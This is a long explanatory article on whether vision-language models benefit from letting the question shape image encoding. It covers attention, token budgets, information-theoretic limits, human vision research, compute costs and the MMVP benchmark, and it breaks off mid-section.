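# Top-down attention in vision-language models: letting the question guide how an image is processed

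## How a vision-language model processes an image and a question

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and produces text in reply. Chat assistants that accept photographs are a familiar example. In most of these models, one network first turns the image into a list of vectors, and a language model then reads those vectors together with the question. As Han, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaLoop*, the first network therefore processes the image the same way for every question, whether the answer lies in one small detail or depends on how distant parts of the scene relate.

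People's goals affect what they take in when they look at something, and researchers are increasingly studying whether models would benefit if the question similarly influenced how they process an image. Much of this work is called "top-down attention". Understanding it requires knowing where in the computation the question enters, which one example can show. In *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder*, Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues (2025) imagine a photograph of a dog, a man leaning on a fence, and bushes on either side, with the question "What is the man leaning on?"

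### From pixels to visual tokens

Most current models connect a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model in sequence, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on reducing the visual data a language model processes. The vision encoder turns pieces of the image into feature vectors. It is usually a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design by applying the transformer, the architecture behind language models, directly to images.

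Transformers work on sequences, so the encoder first cuts the image into a sequence of square patches. An image $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide, cut into patches $P$ pixels on a side, gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. The model used by Thirukovalluru and colleagues divides a large photograph into tiles of 448 × 448 pixels, and with $P = 14$ each tile yields 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. Each patch consists of 588 colour values (14 × 14 pixels, three colours), which a learned linear map turns into a single vector. In the "Large" model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, this vector is 1,024 numbers long, and the model adds a second learned vector to it to mark the patch's position. Before training, the position vectors contain no information about the image's two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn from data that one patch lies below another.

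The sequence then passes through a stack of layers (24 in the Large model). Each layer has an attention step, in which patches exchange information, and a small feed-forward network that processes each patch separately. Both add their output to each patch's vector. Very loosely, a patch's vector might start out representing "brownish, with a diagonal edge" and end up representing "elbow, resting on a rail".

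### Attention

The exchange of information follows a formula from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The network uses three learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value vector from each token's vector. The query represents the kind of information that would be useful at that token's position, the key represents the kind available there, and the value is the content passed on to other positions. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are these vectors stacked into matrices, and $d$ is the number of entries in each key.

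To update the patch on the man's elbow, the network multiplies that patch's query with the key of every patch in the tile, which gives one score per patch, and divides the scores by $\sqrt{d}$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this division, long vectors produce scores so large that training stalls. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. If the elbow patch could draw on only three other patches, showing fence, shirt and sky, with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new information for the elbow patch would be the average of the three patches' values in those proportions. A real layer runs several such computations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. Each head updates all patches at once, so a tile of 1,024 patches needs about a million weights per head in every layer.

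When queries, keys and values all come from the same set of tokens, as they do here, the operation is self-attention. In cross-attention, the queries come from one set and the keys and values from another. Vaswani and colleagues used it for translation, so that each word of the German output could gather information from the English input. The direction matters for images because cross-attention changes only the vectors on the side that supplies the queries. In Flamingo, an early vision-language model, words supply the queries and patches supply the keys and values, so the words pick up visual information and the patches stay the same. *Steerable Visual Representations* (Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) reverses this in its SteerViT model, where patches supply the queries and gather information from the words of a text prompt.

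A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Before the softmax, the network sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. Language models need this mask because they are trained to predict the next word, and the prediction must not use that word as input. Vision transformers normally have no such mask. Each patch can attend to every other patch in its tile, but not to patches in other tiles, because the encoder processes each tile independently.

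This computation doesn't use the question. The elbow's query and all the keys come from the image alone, so the weights would be the same if the user had asked about the colour of the dog.

### The projector and the token budget

The encoder's output vectors rarely have the length that the language model expects, so a projector converts them. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced LLaVA, which became a template for many later models. Its projector is just one learned matrix that multiplies each feature vector. They first trained only this matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained it together with the language model. They kept the vision encoder frozen throughout.

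Each vector that comes out of the projector is a visual token. It represents part of the image, and the language model processes it like a word. Many projectors also reduce the number of tokens. The setup of Thirukovalluru and colleagues merges each 2 × 2 block of patches, so a tile of 1,024 patches becomes 256 visual tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL also merges 2 × 2 blocks, using a two-layer network, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Google's Gemma 3 merges more patches into each token. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), it resizes the image to 896 × 896 pixels, encodes 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens. Each token then represents a square of 56 × 56 pixels, so the man's elbow, the top rail and some bush might all have to share one vector.

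The token budget is the number of visual tokens the language model receives for an image. Some models cut an image into as many as 36 tiles. At 256 tokens per tile, that makes 9,216 visual tokens, while the question has perhaps ten tokens.

### Where the encoders come from

Most vision-language models start from a pretrained image encoder. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP's image and text encoders together to match images with their captions, using 400 million pairs from the internet. SigLIP, introduced by Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, also learns to match images with text, but its loss scores each pair separately instead of normalising over the whole batch. DINOv2, by Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), learns from images alone. In *A Strong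 Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the nine highest-scoring combinations of encoder and language model all used a version of SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP.

CLIP and SigLIP learn from language, but in the standard setup language cannot direct how they process an image. After training, model builders discard the text encoder and keep the image encoder, whose only input is pixels.

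In some recent models, the encoder is trained together with the rest of the model. Kimi K3's encoder was trained from scratch by next-token prediction, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's was trained jointly with the language model, according to *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026). Errors in the answers then adjust the encoder's weights, so its features come to suit the kinds of questions people ask. But an encoder that receives only pixels still computes the same features for an image whatever the question.

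### From visual tokens to an answer

The question takes a shorter route. The model splits it into text tokens and looks up a vector for each. It then joins visual tokens and text tokens into one sequence and passes that through the language model, which produces the answer one token at a time. With $V$ now standing for the visual tokens (an unlucky clash with the values in the attention formula), $x$ for the question and $a_i$ for the $i$-th token of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is

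$$p(a \mid V, x) = \prod_i p(a_i \mid V, x, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

For the photograph, the model might produce "A", then process the sequence again with "A" added to the end and produce "fence". At each step, the last token supplies a query and the visual tokens supply keys and values. Ideally, the tokens around the man's arm get large attention weights.

Although the question influences which visual information the language model uses, it usually doesn't change the visual tokens as they pass through the language model's layers. In most current models the visual tokens come before the question, as *Encoded but Unused* (2026) explains, and the causal mask prevents a token from using anything that comes after it. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) found in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* that a question placed before the image can change the visual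 tokens. In principle, any text that shares a bidirectional encoder with the image can also change them. T5Gemma 2, a relative of Gemma 3, has such an encoder, with no causal mask between the words and the visual tokens.

### The pipeline in symbols

Write $I$ for the image, $E$ for the vision encoder, $P$ for the projector and $D$ for the language model. The standard pipeline is then

$$V = P(E(I)), \qquad a \sim D(x, V)$$

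where the second part means that the model draws its answer $a$ from the probabilities that $D$ computes. The question $x$ appears only in $D$. This is question-blind encoding: the visual features are the same whatever the user asks. Many papers call it "query-agnostic". The alternative is

$$V = P(E(I \mid x)), \qquad a \sim D(x, V)$$

where the bar means "given". Now the question enters twice, once while the encoder is computing the features and once when the language model reads them. This is question-conditioned encoding, and the literature has a whole string of names for it, among them "query-aware", "instruction-guided", "text-guided" and "steerable". A practical consequence follows directly from the notation. A system can compute $E(I)$ once and reuse it for twenty questions about the same photograph, whereas $E(I \mid x)$ needs a fresh run of the encoder, or part of it, for each.

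There are several ways to build $E(I \mid x)$. Thirukovalluru and colleagues feed vectors for the question's words into the encoder alongside the patches, and let the patches attend to them. SteerViT uses cross-attention. Feature-wise modulation scales and shifts each feature channel by amounts computed from the question. A feature vector $h$ becomes $(1 + \gamma) \odot h + \beta$, where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ depend on $x$ and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. *iGVLM* (2026) describes a model that does this in every layer of a CLIP encoder whose original weights stay frozen.

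Other designs are harder to classify. In InstructBLIP, a model from 2023, the question enters the module between the encoder and the language model, so the formula becomes $V = P(E(I), x)$. The visual tokens depend on the question, but the encoder computes the features they come from without it. Other models have no separate vision encoder and project raw patches straight into the language model. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) names Fuyu and Gemma 4 as examples, but *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) lists the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 among the encoder-based models. That survey also finds that the dedicated encoder remains the dominant design. Without an encoder, all the visual processing happens inside the language model, and whether the question can affect it depends on the mask and the order of the prompt.

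A vision-language model has one-way fusion if finished visual features flow to the language side and nothing flows back to change them. LLaVA is a simple example. Flamingo also has one-way fusion, despite its cross-attention, because its text tokens take information from the visual features without changing them. Qwen3-VL gives its language model more visual information by sending features from several layers of the vision encoder into several layers of the language model, but its fusion is still one-way.

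Feedback is a signal computed at a later stage that returns to an earlier stage and changes a second pass there. A model can condition its encoder on the question without feedback by running the encoder only once, as the model of Thirukovalluru and colleagues does. Han and colleagues distinguish conditioning from repetition in their experiments. One version of their model conditions the encoder on the question in a single pass, and another also runs a span of the encoder's layers several times.

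### Two meanings of "top-down attention"

Psychologists distinguish attention directed by a goal, such as looking for one's keys, from attention captured by something conspicuous, such as a flash of light. Anderson, He and colleagues (2017) applied this distinction to neural networks in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*. They call attention top-down when a question or other task-specific context drives it, and bottom-up when it depends on the image alone. In their question-answering model, an object detector picks out regions of the image and computes a feature vector for each. The question then determines a weight for each region without changing its vector, and the model answers from the weighted average.

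Shi, Darrell and Wang (2023) use "top-down attention" in a stricter sense in *Top-Down Visual Attention from Analysis by Synthesis*. Their vision transformer processes the image once, reweights the output according to the goal, and feeds the result back into its own attention layers for a second pass, which produces different features. They remark that a model that encodes image and text separately and merges them afterwards still has a bottom-up visual encoder.

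LLaVA has top-down attention by the definition of Anderson and colleagues, because its answer tokens attend to visual tokens in a way that depends on the question, but its encoder has none by the standard of Shi and colleagues. Whether it is true that vision-language models "lack top-down attention" therefore depends on which definition is being used. The safest check is whether a different question would have changed the visual features themselves.

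A question can influence image processing at several points. It can weight or select finished features, as in the model of Anderson and colleagues. Inside the language model, text tokens can draw information selectively from the visual tokens and, if the prompt order allows, alter them. The question can also influence the encoder while the features are still forming, or guide a second pass through layers that have already run. Finally, it can determine what the model encodes next. For example, after encoding the whole photograph, the system might crop the area around the man's arm and encode that at higher resolution.

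## Why a question-blind encoder can fall short

The usual case against question-blind encoding starts from a shortage of room. An encoder's output has a fixed size, so it can hold only so much about an image, and Ganz, Kittenplon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Question Aware Vision Transformer for Multimodal Reasoning* that small details are likely to go missing. They use this to motivate QA-ViT, an encoder that receives the question as well as the image. Written out as premises, the argument is:

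1. The visual tokens for an image can carry only a limited amount of information.
2. People can ask about more of the image than that amount can cover.
3. No later stage can restore information that the encoder has dropped.

If these claims hold, an encoder that produces the same tokens for every question must work poorly for some questions, while one that receives the question can use its limited capacity for whatever the answer requires. The claim that later stages cannot recover information the encoder discards is a theorem, but the claims about capacity depend on the image, the questions and the token budget, and are less certain than they seem for ordinary photographs.

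### Dropped information stays dropped

Information theorists call the theorem the data processing inequality. Let $W$ stand for the facts about a scene, $V$ for the visual tokens and $a$ for the answer. The mutual information $\mathrm{MI}(W; V)$ is the number of bits by which seeing $V$ reduces one's uncertainty about $W$. If the model works out $a$ from $V$ with no other access to the image, then for any given question

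$$\mathrm{MI}(W; a) \le \mathrm{MI}(W; V).$$

Two photographs might differ only in whether the top rail of a fence is wood or metal. If the encoder produces identical tokens for both, the language model receives identical input and will give "wood" the same probability each time, however large the model is and however long it reasons.

The inequality still allows good guesses. Most garden fences are wooden, so a language model trained on enough text will usually guess the rail's material correctly with no information about the photograph. Later stages can also make information easier to use. The tokens might contain the rail's material in a form that one language model can't extract but a better-trained one can. Only experiments can show whether real models make errors because the tokens lack a detail or because the language model fails to use it.

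Question-conditioned encoders face the same limit. Suppose a system shrinks a 4,000 × 3,000 photograph to a single 448 × 448 tile before encoding it. That leaves about one pixel for every sixty, and if the lettering on the dog's collar is lost, the question can't recover it. The system would have to return to the original file and encode a crop. The question can only prevent losses that happen after it enters the system. Ganz and colleagues raise this problem with InstructBLIP, which uses the question only after the encoder has finished and so can't make up for anything the encoder left out.

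### The INDEX problem

How much a question-blind encoder loses depends on how much information its output can hold and how many different questions might be asked. INDEX is a simple version of this problem from communication complexity, the branch of computer science that counts the bits people must exchange to compute something together. Alice has a string of $n$ bits, and Bob has a number $i$ and needs the $i$-th bit. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing $i$. Alice corresponds to the question-blind encoder, and Bob to the language model, which has the question but not the image.

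Suppose an image settles 1,024 independent yes/no facts, and Bob needs one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If he must always be right, Alice has to send at least 1,024 bits. Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), explain why with a counting argument. With 1,023 bits she has $2^{1023}$ possible messages for $2^{1024}$ possible images, so two different images must share a message. If Bob needs a fact on which those images differ, he will give the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them.

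If Bob can speak first, they need only 11 bits instead of 1,024. He sends his index, which takes 10 bits because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and Alice replies with the one bit he wants.

Kremer, Nisan and Ron proved in 1999 that even if Bob may err with some fixed probability below one half, Alice's message must grow in proportion to $n$. The result is now a standard tool. For example, *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) uses it to show how much memory certain algorithms need when they read their data only once, and also credits earlier work by Ablayev.

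Proportional growth still allows decent accuracy with few bits. With 256 bits, a quarter of what certainty requires, Alice could send 256 of the facts and let Bob flip a coin for the others, which would make him right 62.5% of the time on average. She would do better to divide the facts into groups of four and send the majority answer for each group. Bob gives that answer for every fact in the group and, averaged over all possible groups of four, is right 68.75% of the time.

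The ceiling comes from a theorem by Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues, who needed it as a baseline for quantum codes in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*. To store $m$ bits so that a reader can recover any one of them with probability $p$, one needs at least

$$(1 - H(p))\,m \text{ bits}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

$H(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about a yes/no answer that can be guessed correctly with probability $p$. It is 1 when the guess is no better than a coin flip and 0 when the guess is certain to be right.

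Alice's message has 256 bits, so it can reduce the uncertainty about the 1,024 facts by at most 256 bits, leaving at least 768. Bob works out his guesses from the message, so by the data processing inequality, someone who saw only his 1,024 guesses would be at least as uncertain, with an average of at least 0.75 bits left per fact. If Bob's error rate for a fact is $e$, the uncertainty left after seeing his guess is at most $H(e)$. So $H(e)$ must be at least 0.75, which requires an error rate of at least about 21.5%. Ambainis and colleagues state the theorem for a scheme that is equally reliable on every bit, but the curve of $H$ bends downwards, so the limit also applies to average accuracy. If Alice doesn't know the question when she sends her 256 bits, Bob can't average more than about 79% accuracy.

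When there are many facts, Alice and Bob can come close to this limit. They agree beforehand on a well-chosen list of yes/no patterns, and Alice sends the number of the pattern closest to her image. Ambainis and colleagues show that such a scheme needs only a few bits more than the minimum, an excess that grows with the logarithm of $m$.

### How much of this applies to photographs

Unlike Alice's facts, facts about a real scene are not independent. If her 1,024 facts came in blocks of four that always agreed, 256 bits would be enough for perfect accuracy. Photographs have many similar regularities. For example, a patch of sky usually has more sky beside it, and a man leaning on a fence almost certainly has his feet on the ground.

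People's questions are also less varied than Bob's. Suppose 90% of questions concerned the same 256 facts. If Alice sent exactly those and Bob guessed the rest, he would be right 95% of the time. Similarly, an encoder trained on the kinds of questions people ask can learn to keep the facts those questions usually concern, without receiving the question itself.

A shortage of storage can't explain why an encoder that produces 256 visual tokens per tile would miss the rail. A tile of 448 × 448 pixels in three colours, at 8 bits per colour value, takes up about 4.8 million bits. If each token has 1,024 numbers, stored at 16 bits per number, the tokens take up about 4.2 million bits, which in principle is nearly enough for the whole picture. Even if the language model could reliably extract only one bit from each number, the tokens would still carry 262,144 bits, a thousand times Alice's budget.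 The encoder's training is a likelier reason. CLIP's encoder learned to keep whatever helps match an image to its caption, and few captions mention what a fence is made of.

INDEX also applies to the language model. The model keeps the key and value vectors of all the tokens it has processed in a key-value cache, so that it needn't recompute them for each new word. *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* (Haris and Onak, 2025) proves that in the worst case no method can shrink this cache substantially and still approximate the output of attention. In the proof, Alice holds a table of bits and writes each row into the value vector of one token, giving the tokens keys that are almost perpendicular to one another. Bob then enters a single query that points along the key of the row he wants, multiplied by a number large enough for the softmax to put nearly all the weight on that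 row. With 256 tokens and the paper's multiplier, the row gets at least 99.6% of the weight.

If the visual tokens still contain the fact, a question that arrives late can retrieve it almost perfectly with one step of attention. The problem arises when a designer compresses the tokens, and even then the theorem concerns the worst case. Haris and Onak conclude that successful compression has to find and use structure in the data, and images have plenty of it. The capacity argument is therefore weak for an ordinary snapshot encoded with many tokens. It is much stronger when a model must fit an image into a few dozen tokens, or when the image is a street map or a page of small print, with hundreds of details that can't be predicted from one another.

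### Searching without knowing the target

Using the question to guide image processing might also save time. John Tsotsos has argued this about vision in general since the 1980s. *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks* (Tsotsos, 1989) compared two versions of visual search. When the searcher can use knowledge of the target as a guide, search time grows in proportion to the number of items on display. Without that guidance, in the bottom-up version, the problem is NP-complete. No known method solves every large instance of an NP-complete problem in a practical amount of time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *A New Proof of the NP-Completeness of Visual Match* (Rensink, 1989) confirmed the result with a simpler argument, and *Analyzing vision at the complexity level* (Tsotsos, 1990) used it as the foundation of a broad case against bottom-up theories of vision.

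Search is difficult when the target could be any subset of the image. Tsotsos gives the example of finding a hexagon formed by some of the stars in a full sky. A searcher who can only propose a set of points and learn whether it matches may have to try every subset. An image of $P$ pixels has $2^P$ subsets, so a tiny 32 × 32 image has about $10^{308}$.

Brains can search images, so Tsotsos concluded that they must be solving an easier problem. *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* (2017), his review of thirty years of this work, describes ways to simplify the problem. Brute-force search takes on the order of $P^2 \, 2^P \, 2^M$ steps, where $M$ is the number of kinds of feature, such as colour and shape. If the searcher considers only connected regions, in all sizes and positions, $2^P$ falls to roughly $P^{1.5}$, which is 32,768 for the tiny image. A pyramid of increasingly coarse copies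 of the image reduces the number of locations. Attention can then limit the search to some regions and features.

Critics disputed the proofs' relevance to brains. Kube (1991) stated the objection in the title of a commentary, *Unbounded visual search is not both biologically plausible and NP-Complete*. The proofs show that visual search is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items whose sizes and values must meet set totals. But knapsack is hard only when the numbers can be enormous, and a well-known method solves it quickly when they are modest. Tsotsos accepted that such shortcuts exist but replied that they rely on steps with no counterpart in the brain and don't match human response times. He also conceded that ruling out biologically implausible solutions is an unusual way to use complexity theory, and that small or special cases can still be solvable despite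 a worst-case result.

Even if Tsotsos is right about brains, the argument gives limited support to question-conditioned encoders. Connected regions and pyramids account for most of the reduction in search, and neither depends on the task. The intractable version of the search also assumes that knowledge of the target never guides it, whereas the language model in a standard vision-language model has the question when it attends to the visual tokens. Knowing the target is still useful in engineering, as one of several ways to avoid wasted computation.

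### How goals affect human vision

Tsotsos was trying to explain biological vision, and the evidence that goals shape it goes back well before his work. The psychologist Alfred Yarbus recorded a viewer's eye movements over Ilya Repin's painting of a man walking in unexpectedly on a family. Yarbus gave a different instruction each time, such as to judge the people's ages, and where the viewer's eyes rested changed with the instruction.

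Later researchers have repeated the experiment with more people. *The Changing Landscape*, a review of eye movements in scenes, reports that Castelhano and colleagues also found that where people look depends on the task, though the length of each pause did not. In the most recent replication, *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026) recorded 144 participants looking at Repin's painting under seven tasks and measured how long each person spent on each of seven areas.

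They analysed shares of viewing time as well as seconds, because people differ in pace. Two observers doing the same task took about 18 seconds and less than 5 seconds, but they spent 46% and 48% of that time on the visitor and split the rest similarly between the other people and the background. Across the whole group, the task strongly affected these shares. A statistical classifier could also infer the task from the eye movements with better than chance accuracy. Researchers call this the inverse Yarbus problem (*Cognitive strategies revealed by clustering eye movement transitions*). Others have also inferred tasks from eye movements, but *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*, a review, notes that such inferences tend to need extra experimental control and assumptions.

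But eye movements are weak evidence for changing how an encoder works. According to the same review, people see about one per cent of their visual field sharply at any moment, so they have to keep moving their eyes, whereas a vision encoder receives every patch of a tile at the same resolution. Yarbus's viewers were choosing their next input, and the closest equivalent in a model is choosing which part of the image to crop and encode again.

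Attention also works without eye movements, and here the parallel is closer. Robert Desimone and John Duncan proposed in 1995 that objects in view compete for the responses of cells in the visual cortex, and that goals bias this competition. The competition is strongest between objects that activate cells in the same area. Brain-imaging work by Sabine Kastner and colleagues is consistent with this: objects shown together suppress the response to one another, and attending to the location of one of them reduces the suppression. A similar problem arises when a visual token covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels containing an elbow, a rail and part of a bush, because one vector has to represent all three. If the question could bias what goes into that vector, it might represent the rail more clearly.

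### Adding attention to a neural network

Measurements of the brain can't easily show whether such changes in activity cause better performance. To test this, Lindsay and Miller (2018) built the changes into an artificial network in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*. They started from a theory that attention raises or lowers each neuron's activity across the whole visual field, according to how strongly the neuron prefers the feature a person is looking for.

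Lindsay and Miller used VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers. Each layer contains many feature maps, which are grids of units that all respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. They replaced the network's final layer with 20 yes/no classifiers, one per object category, and trained these on ordinary photographs. They then tested whether the classifiers could detect a given category in harder images, made by laying two photographs transparently over each other or arranging four in a 2 × 2 grid. Without attention, the classifiers were right 64.4% of the time on the overlaid images and 55.6% on the grids, compared with 50% for guessing.

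To add attention, they multiplied the activity of every unit in a feature map by $1 + s f$, where $s$ sets the strength and $f$ measures how much more than usual the map responds to the target category. $f$ is negative for maps that respond less than usual. This is feature-wise modulation with scaling but no shift. At the strength that worked best in later layers, the scaling changed activity by 28.5% on average.

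Applying the scaling to the last convolutional layer raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on the overlaid images and 22.8 on the grids, to roughly 83% and 78%. Applying it to earlier layers helped less, and applying it to all layers at once did no better than applying it to one. Reversing the preferences lowered accuracy, and scaling activity without regard to preference didn't raise it.

Boosting everything associated with clocks makes the network more likely to report a clock whether or not there is one. At moderate strengths in the last layer, correct detections rose much more than false alarms, but at high strengths false alarms caught up and accuracy fell. The main reported gains use the strength that worked best for each layer and category, so they are upper estimates.

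The differences between layers weaken the case for bringing the question in early. In VGG-16, the goal helped most when it changed features that were nearly finished, and a late change could not have helped so much if the early layers had discarded what the classifiers needed. Lindsay and Miller found that attention worked poorly in earlier layers partly because the pattern a feature map responds to is only loosely related to its effect on the final decision, especially in early layers. When they based attention on that effect instead of on the preferred pattern, it worked better in the middle layers, but the best result still came at the end of the network and was no higher. So a question might do more in the middle of an encoder if training determined how to use it there.

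Attention in the brain also shifts and shrinks the region of space to which a neuron responds. A later study of attention to locations, *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance*, tested these spatial changes and the amplification of responses separately in a neural network. Amplification improved performance, but the spatial changes didn't, at least at the scale expected in primates.

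### Whether goals change what people see

Neural responses and test scores don't directly measure what a person sees. Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1999 that knowledge and belief cannot affect an early stage of vision. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after one has measured them. Pylyshyn allowed that goals can still act before and after this stage, when attention selects what early vision works on and when judgement interprets the result.

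Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl extended the criticism in their 2016 article "Cognition does not affect perception". They argued that reports of desires and beliefs changing what people see have more ordinary explanations, such as confusing perception with judgement, or participants guessing the purpose of the study. For example, other researchers had found that people who recalled doing something unethical rated a room as darker. Firestone and Scholl repeated the study with a rating scale made of grey patches. If guilt darkened people's vision, the patches would look darker too, and the two effects should cancel out. But people who recalled doing something unethical still rated the room as darker, so the difference can't have come from how the room looked.

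Many of the replies concerned attention. Firestone and Scholl treat most of its effects as changes in the input to vision, much like turning one's head. Gary Lupyan objected that attributing an effect to attention doesn't make it any less perceptual. Marisa Carrasco and colleagues had reported in 2004 that attending to a faint pattern makes its contrast look higher. Andy Clark and others hold that the brain constantly tests predictions against its input, a view close to the analysis by synthesis that Shi and colleagues based their model on.

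Both camps accept that goals direct attention, but they disagree about whether goals change the visual processing itself. The same distinction separates a model that crops the image from one that conditions its encoder on the question. Evidence about people can't show which design is better, because an engineer can connect the question to any layer, however the brain works.

### The cost of encoding again for every question

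The main practical objection to question-conditioned encoding is that it prevents reuse: for $K$ questions about one image, a fully conditioned encoder runs $K$ times instead of once. The language model loses out as well. When the visual tokens come first in the prompt, the causal mask ensures that nothing in the question affects them. The system can therefore keep their keys and values in the cache and process only the new words each time a question arrives. If the question changes the visual tokens, the cached entries no longer apply. Write $e$ for the cost of encoding the image, $v$ for the cost of passing the visual tokens through the language model, and $q$ for the cost of handling a question and its answer. The totals are then

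$$e + v + Kq \quad \text{(question-blind, cached)}, \qquad K(e + v + q) \quad \text{(question-conditioned)}.$$

A model might split a large photograph into 36 tiles, each with 1,024 patches and 256 visual tokens, and answer twenty separate questions of ten tokens each. The workload, excluding the answers, is as follows.

| Arrangement | Patches through the encoder | Tokens through the language model |
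|---|---|---|
| Question-blind, visual tokens cached | 36,864 | 9,416 |
| Question-blind, no cache | 36,864 | 184,520 |
| Question-conditioned | 737,280 | 184,520 |

Conditioning takes about twenty times as much computation at both stages, but caching takes memory. In a language model with 32 layers, and keys and values of 4,096 numbers each, the cache for 9,216 visual tokens takes up nearly 5 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. Many models reduce this by sharing keys and values between attention heads, but the cache still has to be stored until the next question.

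A partly conditioned encoder can still reuse some computation across questions. QA-ViT brings in the question only in the upper layers, so the lower layers' output for an image is the same for every question and a system could store it. Suppose an encoder has 24 layers and the question enters the last six. Twenty questions about one image then take 18 + 20 × 6 = 138 layer computations, compared with 24 for a question-blind encoder and 480 for a fully conditioned one. The language model still has to process every visual token again for each question.

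How much extra computation a question-conditioned encoder needs depends on the use. Someone who photographs a sign and asks for a translation has one question, so either kind of encoder runs once, and the only extra computation is the small amount needed to feed in the question. The gap is much larger in a long conversation about one contract, because the conditioned encoder has to run again for each question. It is larger still when searching a library of a million photographs. A question-blind system can encode them all in advance and compare each new query with the stored features, whereas a fully conditioned one would have to run its encoder a million times per query.

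With video, conditioning the encoder on the question can reduce total computation. Suppose a system monitors a garden camera with the fixed instruction "Tell me when the dog gets over the fence", and the camera sends two frames a second, or 7,200 an hour. Every frame is new, so a blind encoder and a conditioned one would both have to run 7,200 times, and the system needs to process the instruction only once. If conditioning also made it possible to describe each frame in 64 tokens instead of 256, the language model would receive about 460,000 tokens in that hour instead of 1.8 million.

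The saving lasts only while the instruction stays the same. If the owner later asks what colour the van outside was, features computed for an instruction about the dog may contain nothing about the van. The system would then have to encode up to 7,200 frames again, provided it had kept the recording.

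## Whether missing detail is lost in the encoder or ignored by the language model

Running the encoder again for every question is worth the extra computation only if the encoder is losing the detail. If the visual tokens already contain the detail and the language model fails to use it, a question-conditioned encoder would change the wrong part of the model. Both failures produce the same wrong answer, so researchers have had to look inside the models to tell them apart.

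### Pairs of images that CLIP confuses

The best-known evidence for loss in the encoder is the MMVP benchmark (Multimodal Visual Patterns), which Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Eyes Wide Shut?*. To find CLIP's mistakes, they compared it with DINOv2, which learns from images alone. They computed one embedding per image with each encoder for photographs from two large collections, then kept pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.) If two images look plainly different and CLIP gives them nearly the same vector, it has probably encoded at least one of them ambiguously.

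They then inspected the pairs by hand and wrote questions about the details CLIP had missed, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The benchmark has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25%. People got 95.7% of the individual questions right. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing on pairs, while LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP did worse.

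A model that guessed separately for each image would get 25% of the pairs right, so a lower score is odd. A model that gives both images the same answer gets almost none right, because the two images normally have different correct answers.

Later models do much better. *AMVICC* (Basappa, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on the MMVP questions. Their pair scores, averaged over nine question categories, include 84% for Llama 3.2 90B, 71% for GPT-4o, 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for Grok 4. The mean for all eleven was 64%. The questions have been public since January 2024, so some of this progress may come from models having seen them in training.

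The old pattern still appears in some cases. On the nine pairs about viewpoint, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 10 of 18 questions correctly but got both right in only one pair. It must have got exactly one right in each of the other eight, as a model would if it gave the same answer for both images.

Identical answers don't show whether the encoder or the language model is at fault. The tokens for the two images might be too similar to tell apart, or the language model might be ignoring them and answering from patterns learned in training. Tong and colleagues had two further reasons for attributing the failure to the encoder, but both have weaknesses.

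One piece of evidence that the encoder loses the detail is a correlation. *Eyes Wide Shut?* sorted its questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation and counting, and built a second test, MMVP-VLM, in which a CLIP-type model matches two images to two descriptions. Ten such models scored between 19% and 39%, and making them larger helped with only two of the patterns. Across the nine patterns, CLIP's scores correlated above 0.7 with those of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both of which use CLIP's encoder. But with only nine patterns, a correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The score for each pattern is also noisy, because it rests on only 15 pairs and a single pair moves it by 6.67 percentage points (*Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, 2026). The correlation might also have a shared cause, since language models and CLIP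 might both struggle with orientation because people rarely write about it.

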